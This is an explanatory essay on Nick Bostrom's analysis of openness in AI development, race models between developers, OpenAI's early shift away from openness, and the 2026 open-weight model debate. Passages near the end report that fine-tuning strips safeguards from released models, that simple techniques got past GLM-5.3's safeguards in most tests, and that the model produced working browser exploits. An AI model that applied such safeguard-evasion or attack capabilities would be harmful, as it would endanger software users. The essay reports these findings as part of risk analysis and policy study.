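# Nick Bostrom on openness in AI development: the 2017 analysis, the open-weights debate and his later views

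## What did Bostrom mean by openness, and what good did he expect from it?

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) is a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. He asked whether the world is better off when AI developers share their code, their science and their plans. He thought it mostly was in the near term, but feared that in the long term sharing could make for a closer race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. The paper began as a technical report of the institute and was circulating by 4 May 2016, when the technology publisher O'Reilly linked to it in its reading list, *Four short links* (2016). The peer-reviewed journal *Global Policy* accepted it that November, published Bostrom's article (2017) online the following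 February and printed it in the May issue. The debate has since shifted to the release of AI models that anyone can download, a practice Bostrom did not discuss.

### The setting

When Bostrom wrote, the large AI labs published much of what they found. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers, sometimes with the source code. All four companies had also released software platforms that outsiders could use to build their own machine-learning systems. Commercial interests still guided the work, as Fortune (2015) noted when it reported the founding of OpenAI.

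OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", encouraged its researchers to publish papers and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. In an interview that Bostrom later quoted, co-chair Elon Musk reasoned that the best defence against misuse is to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". The other co-chair, Sam Altman, expected that many AIs, held by many people, would keep the occasional bad actor in check, much as the many decent people do now.

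Six days after the announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on Slate Star Codex. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes the design while still testing it, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on. Alexander granted that openness would guard against monopoly in a world where AI improves slowly and is easy to control. But he saw no good reason to bet on that world, and he thought monopoly was a much smaller evil than extinction. Others took OpenAI's side, including Hibbard (2016), whose *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* answered Alexander by defending open source AI and calling for public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale projects.

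Alexander's post reached OpenAI's founders quickly. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, emailed it to Musk and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI drew nearer. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, which didn't require the lab to share the science. But he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". The exchange surfaced in the court case Musk v. Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints it; OpenAI (2024) had already published the core of it. So by the time Bostrom's 2016 report circulated, OpenAI's private plan already differed from its public case for openness. In the report,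 Bostrom thanks Hassabis and two other DeepMind founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for comments.

### What counted as openness

Bostrom used "openness" as shorthand for releasing all relevant source code and platforms into the public domain, continuously and as promptly as practicable, and publishing freely about the algorithms and scientific insights that come out of the research. The big labs of 2016 were less open than this, but a lab could also go further. Bostrom pointed out that it could install always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow its meetings, or hire out its staff as consultants to other groups. He described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each of which comes in degrees.

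Bostrom's dimensions of openness are source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities (what a developer's systems can do, and what it expects them to do soon) and goals, which he grouped with values and governance. A developer can be open on some of these and closed on others. It might, for example, publish its safety methods and board structure but keep its algorithms secret. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) sorted the list into technical information, such as papers, data and code, and strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the composition of ethics boards. According to Krakovna's summary, Bostrom thought that openness about strategic information was likely beneficial in both the short and the long run, and that openness about technical information was good in the short run but possibly bad later. The summary is fair except on capabilities and forecasts, where Bostrom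 found mixed effects.

The list does not include trained weights. The programmers of a neural network write code that fixes its structure and training procedure. Training then adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the network performs well. The weights determine how the finished model turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. The standard for an open source model also covers components such as source code, training data and documentation, and requires terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the model.

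Bostrom wrote about code and science and never about releasing trained weights. His slides for a talk in January 2017, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (2017), don't list weights among the forms of openness either. A lab could therefore fully meet his definition and still keep its trained models to itself. The omission matters because someone with the weights already has a working model, without needing the data and the great deal of computing power it takes to produce one from the code. The developer cannot recall the model once its weights are released, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, and users can get around its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, that is, by training it further.

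### Does openness speed AI up?

Bostrom split the near-term case in two. Does openness make AI develop and spread faster? And is faster better?

Bostrom thought the short-term effects of openness were fairly easy to judge. Software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and another copy of a program costs almost nothing. When a developer releases existing code, more people can use it immediately. He expected the benefit to be small because so much was already public.

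In the medium term, new research has time to begin and reach practical use, so somebody must have a reason to pay for it. Bostrom drew on an economic tradition that goes back to Joseph Schumpeter's work of 1942. A firm that alone controls an idea can charge more than a copy costs, so some people who would have benefited go without, which economists call a loss of static efficiency. But the prospect of monopoly profit also gives firms a reason to fund new ideas, which improves dynamic efficiency. If everyone can copy an idea immediately, the firm that funded it may not recover its costs and may not fund another.

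That worry applies to a law, regulation or cultural norm that pushes every developer towards openness. Bostrom argued that several incentives to innovate would remain under such a rule. Firms do original research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill they need to keep up with the state of the art. Copying takes time and effort, so an originator keeps a head start even without legal protection. An originator may also own a complementary asset, something that gains value from the new idea. A mining company that invents a better extraction technique profits from its own hard-to-reach ore even if rivals copy the technique. A software firm can give away a program and sell technical support for it.

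Labs also have a selfish reason to be open, because openness helps them hire. Researchers prefer employers who let them publish, since publication shows their skill to peers and future employers, and the most capable young researchers have the most to gain. Sutskever had given Musk the same reason for openness in private.

Openness would also remove some inefficiencies, including "patent thickets" and the duplicated effort of labs that keep secrets from each other. With considerations on both sides, Bostrom declined to say whether a general rule of openness would help or hinder progress. He added that slightly slower progress could still leave people better off, because they would gain free access immediately, but much slower progress would outweigh that gain. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose free access immediately raises the value people get from AI by 10 percent, but that value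 then grows half a percentage point a year more slowly. People would remain better off under openness for roughly twenty years, or for a little over three years if growth were three points slower.

If only one lab chooses to share, other firms keep their patents and secrets, so most of their incentives remain and the sharing still brings benefits. But in a 2003 growth model by Gilles Saint-Paul, a philanthropist who gives innovations away can, for some parameter values, lower both growth and welfare by crowding out a disproportionate amount of private innovation. Bostrom noted that the model has critics. He guessed that a philanthropic funder would speed progress more by working openly, at least if the research concerned theory or better processes rather than a product that competes directly with commercial ones.

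More recent models suggest that the selfish reasons for openness weaken as the technology gets better. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, describe a developer who chooses a level of openness ω, from 0 (closed) to 1 (everything public, with no restrictions on use). A specialist firm then adapts the model, which earns revenue r. Before costs, the developer receives

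(εω + δ(1 − ω)) × r

where ε stands for the reputational gain from openness and δ for the share of revenue that the developer has negotiated. At full openness only reputation pays. As the quality of the initial model rises, the developer in general comes to prefer closure even where reputation pays well, since subscriptions and licences bring in plenty without the specialist's improvements. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) reaches a similar result by another route: the larger a firm's quality lead over open alternatives, the stronger its reason to stay closed.

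These are stylised economic models of releasing a product. Bostrom's point about reputation concerned publication, and a lab can publish papers without giving away its best AI model. Still, if the economic models are roughly right, developers will be least likely to choose openness where the technology is most valuable. Users may not always gain from openness either. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a developer may combine greater openness with a higher fee, which can discourage firms from adapting the model.

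### Is faster AI better?

Bostrom answered his second question largely by extrapolating from past technology. About 1.2 million people die on the roads each year, and AI-enabled vehicles could eventually reduce that number to a low level. McKinsey had forecast an economic impact of several trillion dollars a year by 2025. He weighed these benefits against autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, surveillance that helps regimes target dissidents, and accidents in complex automated infrastructure. He could also imagine favourable effects for each of these, such as fewer civilian deaths in war.

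A developer can make an exception and withhold work that has a single, dangerous use. Bostrom remarked that he had not heard anyone call for open-source autonomous weapons. Such exceptions are harder to make for basic research. Work on deep learning is exciting because it seeks general solutions, and publishing a general solution makes it available for every use, including dangerous ones.

Bostrom expected near-term AI to affect jobs much as earlier automation had. Industrialisation imposed great burdens on many people at first and later brought large gains in health, income and life expectancy. He thought that expecting a worse balance from AI would seem to require the luddite view that perhaps most current technological development does net harm. This comparison is the weakest step in the near-term case, because it holds only if AI keeps behaving like earlier labour-saving machinery. Bostrom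 adopted that assumption as "a first-order approximation" with little argument. He was more guarded about inequality, because free software helps people who cannot pay, but technically skilled users had historically been the keenest adopters of open source.

Bostrom's conclusions depended on whether openness was one lab's choice or a general rule. He thought that if developers chose to be somewhat more open about basic research and process innovations, the near- and medium-term effects would probably be good on balance, and AI would advance faster. He called the effect of outside pressure to be open on the pace of progress ambiguous.

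### What outsiders could do for safety

Bostrom also considered whether openness might make AI safer by letting outside experts improve a system's safety. It would equally let them improve the system's performance, so at first glance the two effects cancel. Openness makes AI safer in this way only if safety work gains more from outsiders than performance work does.

Bostrom thought openness might improve safety, partly because outside critics can correct a lab's biases. A lab that overrates its system's abilities will soon find out, since performance is easy to test, but it gets far less feedback if it overrates the system's safety. That leaves more room for optimism and groupthink. Bostrom drew a comparison with the dispute over experiments that enhance dangerous flu viruses, in which epidemiologists, who work in a neighbouring field, debated with the flu researchers closest to the work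 whether it was wise.

Outsiders may also have different motives from people inside a lab. Safety is a public good, so everyone benefits from it no matter who provides it. Insiders probably have stronger private reasons to make the system effective, so outsiders and their funders may put a larger share of their effort into safety. But Bostrom noted that outsiders might prefer performance work because it is more fun or shows off more skill. An exceptionally altruistic lab might also dilute its focus on safety by admitting less conscientious people. He added that most groups will think themselves exceptional whether or not they are, which makes this argument a convenient excuse for secrecy.

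Bostrom offered no data on who works on what, so both arguments remain conjectures. People still make them, now about open-weight models. OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* lists independent experts' ability to evaluate risks and vulnerabilities among the benefits, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open-weight models with enabling safety research.

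Openness might also make it easier for rival developers to cooperate. If they expect to benefit fully from advanced AI even if they lose the race to build it, they have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. Openness today could make that expectation credible by establishing a norm or a commitment that a lab cannot easily abandon. Bostrom recognised that a policy a lab can reverse gives no such assurance. The plan Sutskever had sketched, to be open now and less open later, was reversible, so any reassurance to rivals would have had to come from a separate promise to share the benefits.

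Bostrom had the fewest doubts about openness on safety techniques. He wrote that it "seems unambiguously good", so long as a lab that shares them does not reveal much else, because an explanation of how to control a system can also reveal how the system works. He wanted labs to help external researchers contribute, provided the labs could do so without disclosing too much sensitive information. That condition is hardest to meet where outsiders have most to offer, since useful work on a particular system may require detailed information about it and close access to it.

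Bostrom generally welcomed openness about goals, values and governance. He expected it to favour projects whose aims appeal to a wide range of people, and thought it might build trust and so reduce the pressure to compromise on safety. Statements of good intent are easy to make, and Bostrom also wanted arrangements that give competitors a stake in each other's success. He suggested cross-holdings of stock, joint research ventures and pledges of collaboration, perhaps with a trusted neutral party to monitor the organisations' progress and help settle their disputes.

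## Why did he think openness could make the race to superintelligence more dangerous?

Bostrom judged the long-term effects of openness by how it would affect two problems that very advanced AI would raise. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people and institutions that such AI empowers use it for the common good. A developer could solve the control problem and then use an obedient system to dominate everyone else.

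Bostrom worried less about openness speeding up AI than about how close together it would leave the developers at the end of the race. Faster progress would give the world less time to solve the control problem. He also expected safety researchers to share most of their work anyway, so extra openness would mainly speed up everything else. But an earlier superintelligence might prevent other dangers, such as engineered diseases or nuclear war. He gave these effects little weight because he expected a bit more openness to change the pace of AI only modestly.

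### How sharing narrows the lead

A secretive lab can pull ahead by finding an algorithm its rivals lack. If everyone has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, that advantage disappears, and labs differ mainly in computing power and data. Bostrom therefore expected openness to bring more developers near the front and shrink the gap between the leader and the rest.

A developer with a small lead can't easily pause to work on safety. Suppose engineers can only build and test part of the control mechanism once the rest of the AI is fully functional, and that this takes six months. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead may be overtaken by someone less careful and lose its influence over what happens next. The number of rivals also matters, because a large enough group will probably include at least one that goes ahead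 without safeguards. If each rival independently has a 5 percent chance of doing so (an invented figure), the chance that at least one does is 14 percent with three rivals and 64 percent with twenty. Twenty developers will also find it harder to agree to wait.

The leader also loses the option of using a safe system that performs worse. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far enough ahead could use the slower AI until someone found a control method that didn't reduce its speed. Even if no such method existed, the developer might use the time to arrange worldwide coordination to stop anyone from launching faster and more dangerous systems.

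The argument depends on certain conditions. If engineers can finish the control work in advance, the leader has no need to pause at the end. If one developer has far more computing power than the others, it may keep a long lead even after everyone shares their code. A developer with a lead also might not use the extra time for safety work. Bostrom argued that openness takes away the option to use it that way, but he didn't estimate how often a leader would have done so.

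### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a mathematical precursor to this idea, models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower its score. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

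A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is the one in which teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning, compared with losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

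s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Safety falls as n rises because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter.

If every team knows every capability, the top team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. Halving a narrow lead therefore halves the winner's safety level. This result is the part of the model closest to the argument about pausing.

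With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. For example, with e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

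In this model, the race is never more dangerous when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Bostrom cited this result in a note to his openness paper as a reason to think transparency about capabilities could worsen the race even if it revealed nothing about how to build AI. The note is a little too general, because when enmity is below its maximum and capability matters little, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

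The model doesn't include code sharing, so applying it to openness means estimating how sharing would change its variables. Sharing would bring in more teams (a higher n) and probably narrow the range of capabilities (a lower μ), both of which usually raise the danger. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technology among the ways to reduce enmity (e), which lowers the danger. These effects can nearly cancel. With μ = 2 and all capabilities public, two teams at e = 1 face a 42 percent chance of disaster, while five teams at e = 0.5 face a 45 percent chance. The model makes the racing argument precise, but it can't be used to determine whether openness is dangerous overall without an estimate of how much sharing reduces enmity.

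### What changes when luck matters

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 in k gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6 and 99 percent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the 2013 model.

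Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck matters little. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close cut corners on safety. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners does little to improve a rival's chances of winning, so the first effect outweighs the second. In a simulation with high enmity between rivals, private knowledge became safer at about m = 6, where m measures how decisive the race is.

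They illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile forces, and the United States, believing itself behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented that race. But when the launch of Sputnik in 1957 accurately showed that the Soviet Union was a close rival, the United States sped up its satellite programme.

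The authors expect races to be most decisive in their final stages, where Bostrom saw the danger. Their result weakens the case against openness about capabilities in earlier stages. It doesn't test his claim about sharing code, because the states in their model learn about each other's strength without becoming stronger.

They also considered a case where the loser's safety level affects the risk, as it would if each state ran dangerous tests during development. Both states then took fewer precautions, which is worrying if many developers are working near the front.

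A longer lead may not always make the race safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a laggard leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up, if it is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. But between bitter enemies, a larger gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this work, presumably because a laggard that dreads losing has more reason to gamble. Secrecy that lengthens the lead could therefore backfire if it also makes the rivals more hostile.

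### Who would end up with power

On the political problem, Bostrom accepted part of Musk's case for openness. If several developers are close together in the race, any one of them is less likely to become powerful enough to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself.

Bostrom was less sure how openness would affect existing powers. Once everyone has the algorithms, computing power matters more. Many countries have some of it, money can buy more, and governments can control it to a degree. Openness would therefore tie influence over AI more closely to existing wealth and political power. Under secrecy, a single breakthrough could give control to one company or a few individuals.

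But openness also takes away an advantage of large organisations. A developer that works in complete secrecy must find every key idea itself, which favours big teams. If everyone publishes everything except the last idea, a small group may find it first. Bostrom put this into a toy model in a note. Suppose an AI still needs k ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate r per year. Within y years a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability p, and a team of n finds it with probability q, where

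p = 1 − exp(−ry)

q = 1 − exp(−rny)

The chance of finding all k ideas is p^k for the individual and q^k for the team, so the team is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed.

With ry = 0.1 and a team of ten, an individual's chance of finding a given idea (p) is about 9.5 percent and the team's (q) is about 63 percent. The team is therefore 6.6 times as likely as the individual to succeed if one idea is missing, and about 293 times as likely if three are missing. If ten people work separately, the chance that at least one of them finds a single missing idea is 63 percent, the same as for the team. If three ideas are missing, the chance that any one of them finds all three is below 1 percent, against 25 percent for the team. Sharing all but the last idea thus removes most of the advantage of a large team.

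Bostrom called this model too simple to be realistic. It leaves out computing power, so it only fits a world where hardware is plentiful and a final algorithm is the missing piece. In that world, he wrote, openness would make it more likely that a small group captures the future. Musk's argument that openness spreads power holds if developers stay close together, but not if the last insight puts whoever finds it far ahead.

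He also thought openness would make a singleton less likely. A singleton is a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. It could serve a few people or reflect the wishes of many, so someone who opposes rule by a small group might still want one because it could solve problems that independent powers can't. For example, it might become cheap to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment but remain very expensive to protect against it. With many independent actors, someone would eventually release it by accident, in a war, as blackmail or out of a wish for destruction.

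Bostrom also worried about digital minds, AI workers whose own welfare might matter. Their owners would have reason to keep copying them until one more worker earned only enough to pay for its electricity and hardware. A country that passed laws to protect them could lose business to countries without such laws.

These are good reasons to want strong global coordination, but they don't show that the winner of an AI race would coordinate the world well. Bostrom judged that the political effects of a closer race would, on balance, increase existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. He gave no estimates for comparing a divided world with a lasting tyranny, so this judgement is less secure than his argument about pausing.

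### Many AIs as a safeguard

Altman had hoped that if many people had AIs, they could contain the occasional bad actor. Bostrom considered a related hope, that if developers lost control of one AI, others of similar ability would restrain it. He thought this was a poor argument for openness. The other AIs might not act in human interests either. He pointed out that competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet. AIs built from the same code might also have the same flaw, and openness makes shared code more likely. Or the AIs might interact in ways that nobody foresaw, as much simpler algorithms did in the 2010 "Flash Crash" on the US stock market. And if having several AIs did help, a single developer could build them all and balance their abilities more carefully.

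He then described a more favourable case, in which rival developers give their AIs different goals, no AI or coalition is strong enough to take over, and the AIs compete for human customers much as companies do. A single developer would have little reason to create AIs with such varied goals, since an AI with other goals would not work purely for its maker. But companies compete under a state that enforces the law. Bostrom thought that without such a state, humans might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which hoped to be safe by siding with a strong power.

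The reply works best where control has failed, because a shared flaw could disable the safeguards along with the system they are meant to contain. Even there, it omits that shared code can also help developers spread a fix. It is less effective against Altman's actual argument, which was about people who misuse AI and assumed that most AIs would do what their well-meaning owners wanted. The hominid comparison doesn't address that assumption. The microorganism example is a better answer, because defenders with equally good AI can still lose if attack takes far fewer resources than defence. Bostrom called the net effect of having many AIs unclear, and gave it less weight than the loss of the option to slow down.

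### Whose welfare counts

How much these dangers matter depends partly on the standard of evaluation. A person-affecting standard is based mainly on how outcomes affect people alive now. On this view delay is a serious harm, because almost 1 percent of the population dies each year and superintelligence might greatly reduce that rate. As a rough illustration, if superintelligence ended nearly all deaths, getting it a year earlier would save about 1 percent of the people now alive, which would offset about one percentage point of added extinction risk. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper on timing.

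A closer race also looks more attractive on the person-affecting standard. A future civilisation's resources could be so vast that going from no share to a small one would matter far more to a person than going from a small share to a large one. A race that spreads the benefits widely improves the odds of getting some share. But people alive now would also die in an AI catastrophe, so the standard doesn't automatically favour openness. Bostrom wrote only that the standard makes it "more plausible" that a closer race is desirable.

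By an impersonal standard, the value of an outcome depends on total well-being over time, with future people counted equally. A delay of a few years then matters very little compared with everything that could come later, so the main question is how openness changes existential risk. Losing the option to pause is therefore a major concern. Bostrom weighed it against the benefits of outside safety work and better planning, and he described his conclusions as tentative.

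### Starting open and closing later

A lab might avoid this danger by publishing openly at first and becoming more secretive later. If superintelligence is still far off, most of what a lab publishes today will have spread by the final stage anyway, so publishing it does little to make the race closer. Nuclear physics followed roughly this pattern. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results on fission in 1939 and 1940, before the Americans began to conceal theirs.

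But Bostrom recognised that reversible openness can't reassure rivals that they will share in the benefits. He added that it may be easier to open a closed lab than to close an open one, in which case starting open gives up a valuable option.

In December 2015 Altman promised of OpenAI that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone", in an interview quoted by Slate Star Codex. Weeks later, Sutskever wrote an email about becoming less open. He was thinking of a "hard takeoff", in which AI jumps from modest ability to far beyond human level in a short time. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote in the exchange reprinted by Internal Tech Emails, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware". This is very close to the openness paper's argument that sharing algorithms leaves computing power as the main advantage.

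OpenAI published the email in March 2024, after Musk had sued, to show that he had known its mission did not imply open-sourcing the most advanced AI. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) reported that the lawsuit accused OpenAI of having become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. In its defense, OpenAI pointed to public access to its free product, which hundreds of millions of people used, rather than access to its science.

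The email gives safety as the reason for closing, but OpenAI came to have other reasons. According to OpenAI, its leaders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, and they and Musk agreed that only a for-profit company could raise that much. Money may not have driven the secrecy, but a company with investors has reason to protect its methods at any stage, so outsiders can't take the secrecy as evidence that the dangerous stage had arrived. The move away from openness also wasn't final, as by 2025 Altman was hinting at new open source models in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

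Musk's case went to trial in 2026. The jury found that he had sued too late, and OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the judge accepted its advisory verdict. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original non-profit structure. The verdict therefore did not settle how far a lab's founding promises bind it.

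## Do open-weight models bear out the 2017 analysis?

Meta's Llama models of 2023 performed far worse than the closed models of the time. On a composite of four benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, where 100 represents the best results of the period, the largest Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model was within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which works through problems step by step before answering. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Three days later it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. In August Z.ai, also Chinese, followed with GLM-5.3, which it had trained partly to find software vulnerabilities. According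 to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners. It made the weights public within weeks.

### What a developer gives away with the weights

Bostrom was thinking of code and scientific findings. A rival can use these to learn how to build a system, but must still pay to train it. With released weights, a rival gets the finished system but may learn little about how its makers built it.

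Scott Alexander, who had attacked OpenAI's plan in a 2015 post, returned to this difference in August 2026 in *Open Questions On Open Weights* on Astral Codex Ten. He and other early critics had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with an open model could run their own leading lab. Instead, he wrote, people can use an open-weight model but can't improve it.

Releasing a model's weights mostly spreads the ability to use AI, and much less the ability to build it, so open-weight models are a better test of what Bostrom thought about misuse than of what he thought about the race between AI developers. Releases do help people build AI somewhat. Users can add abilities by fine-tuning, a rival can train its own model on the outputs of a released one, and a model good enough to do AI research would help whoever runs it to build the next one. DeepSeek also published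 a paper on how it trained R1, so that release was partly openness in Bostrom's sense.

### Misuse moved to the centre

Bostrom treated misuse mainly as a near-term issue to monitor. His remedy of withholding work with a single dangerous use does little for a general-purpose model, because the same skill can be used to find flaws and either fix or exploit them. He had noticed this difficulty with basic research, but it is worse with open weights because an attacker doesn't have to turn the research into a working tool.

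In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some future models would be too risky to release openly, "at least initially". They granted that open source had brought substantial net benefits for most software, and that existing models arguably fell short of the most extreme risks. But they expected defenders to lose the advantage that open source usually gives them. When outsiders find a bug in ordinary software, a patch can fix it. With an AI model, attackers can strip out the safeguards or train in new abilities, researchers need a lot of time to find flaws and often have no simple fix, and nobody can make users install the corrected version. Seger and colleagues recommended that developers widen access in stages or give it to researchers and auditors under supervision.

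Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues replied to warnings of this kind in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wanted critics to estimate the marginal risk of a release, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. Such an estimate requires describing the existing threat, the defences already in place, and what the open model changes. They reviewed research on cyberattacks, bioweapons and other misuse, and found it insufficient to estimate the marginal risk.

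Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision, but each release changes the baseline for judging the next. If each new model added 5 percent to the harm attackers can do (an invented figure), no single release would look alarming, but the harm would have doubled after fifteen releases.

The American company Thinking Machines Lab applied a test of this kind to its own open-weight model, Inkling, as described in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Four outside organisations tested the model, which was also fine-tuned to try to bring out its worst capabilities. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It called a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. For stronger models it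 proposed stages such as monitored access through an interface, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers, and access for vetted defenders, with the weights released afterwards if the evidence allowed. This resembles what Seger and colleagues had recommended, and it preserves the choice that Bostrom noted a lab may give up by starting open. However, the stages have to last long enough for defenders to use them, and Z.ai's restricted stage lasted only weeks.

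GLM-5.3 gave the dispute a concrete case. In April 2026 Anthropic, which sells the closed Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, by its account the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but never got past Claude's. They judged that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though it could also help defenders.

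Anthropic has a commercial interest in the failings of a free competitor, but the research group Epoch AI also found the model capable. In a controlled test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users and produced working attacks on six versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

There was less evidence of actual harm. In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out (relayed in Blanco's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Later that month there was a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which people called "Black October". Lambert then wrote, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), that the cyber risks of AI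 models had started to materialise. The episode is weak evidence about the marginal risk of open weights, because disclosing a flaw isn't an attack and people can find flaws with closed models too.

Supporters of open weights draw the opposite lesson from cyberattacks. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 had signed by 3 August, including OpenAI and Google, whose own models are mostly closed. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted Anthropic's absence. The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models comparable to attackers' models and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They gave no figures, and many of them sell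 chips, hosting or software that becomes more valuable when good models are free. The Firefox test also shows the weak point in the argument about defenders, because an attacker could have reached users before the fix did, even though the fix already existed.

The letter also makes the political argument that competition keeps the gains of AI from ending up in a few hands. By October 2026, Seger, who had by then moved to the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, was calling the prevention of concentrated power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). This applies Musk's 2015 argument to weights. Bostrom accepted part of that argument and added that computing power would matter more once everyone had the algorithms. Kimi K3 fits both points. Releasing the weights lets other companies host a model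 that Moonshot lacked the capacity to serve, but only those with a great deal of hardware can do so.

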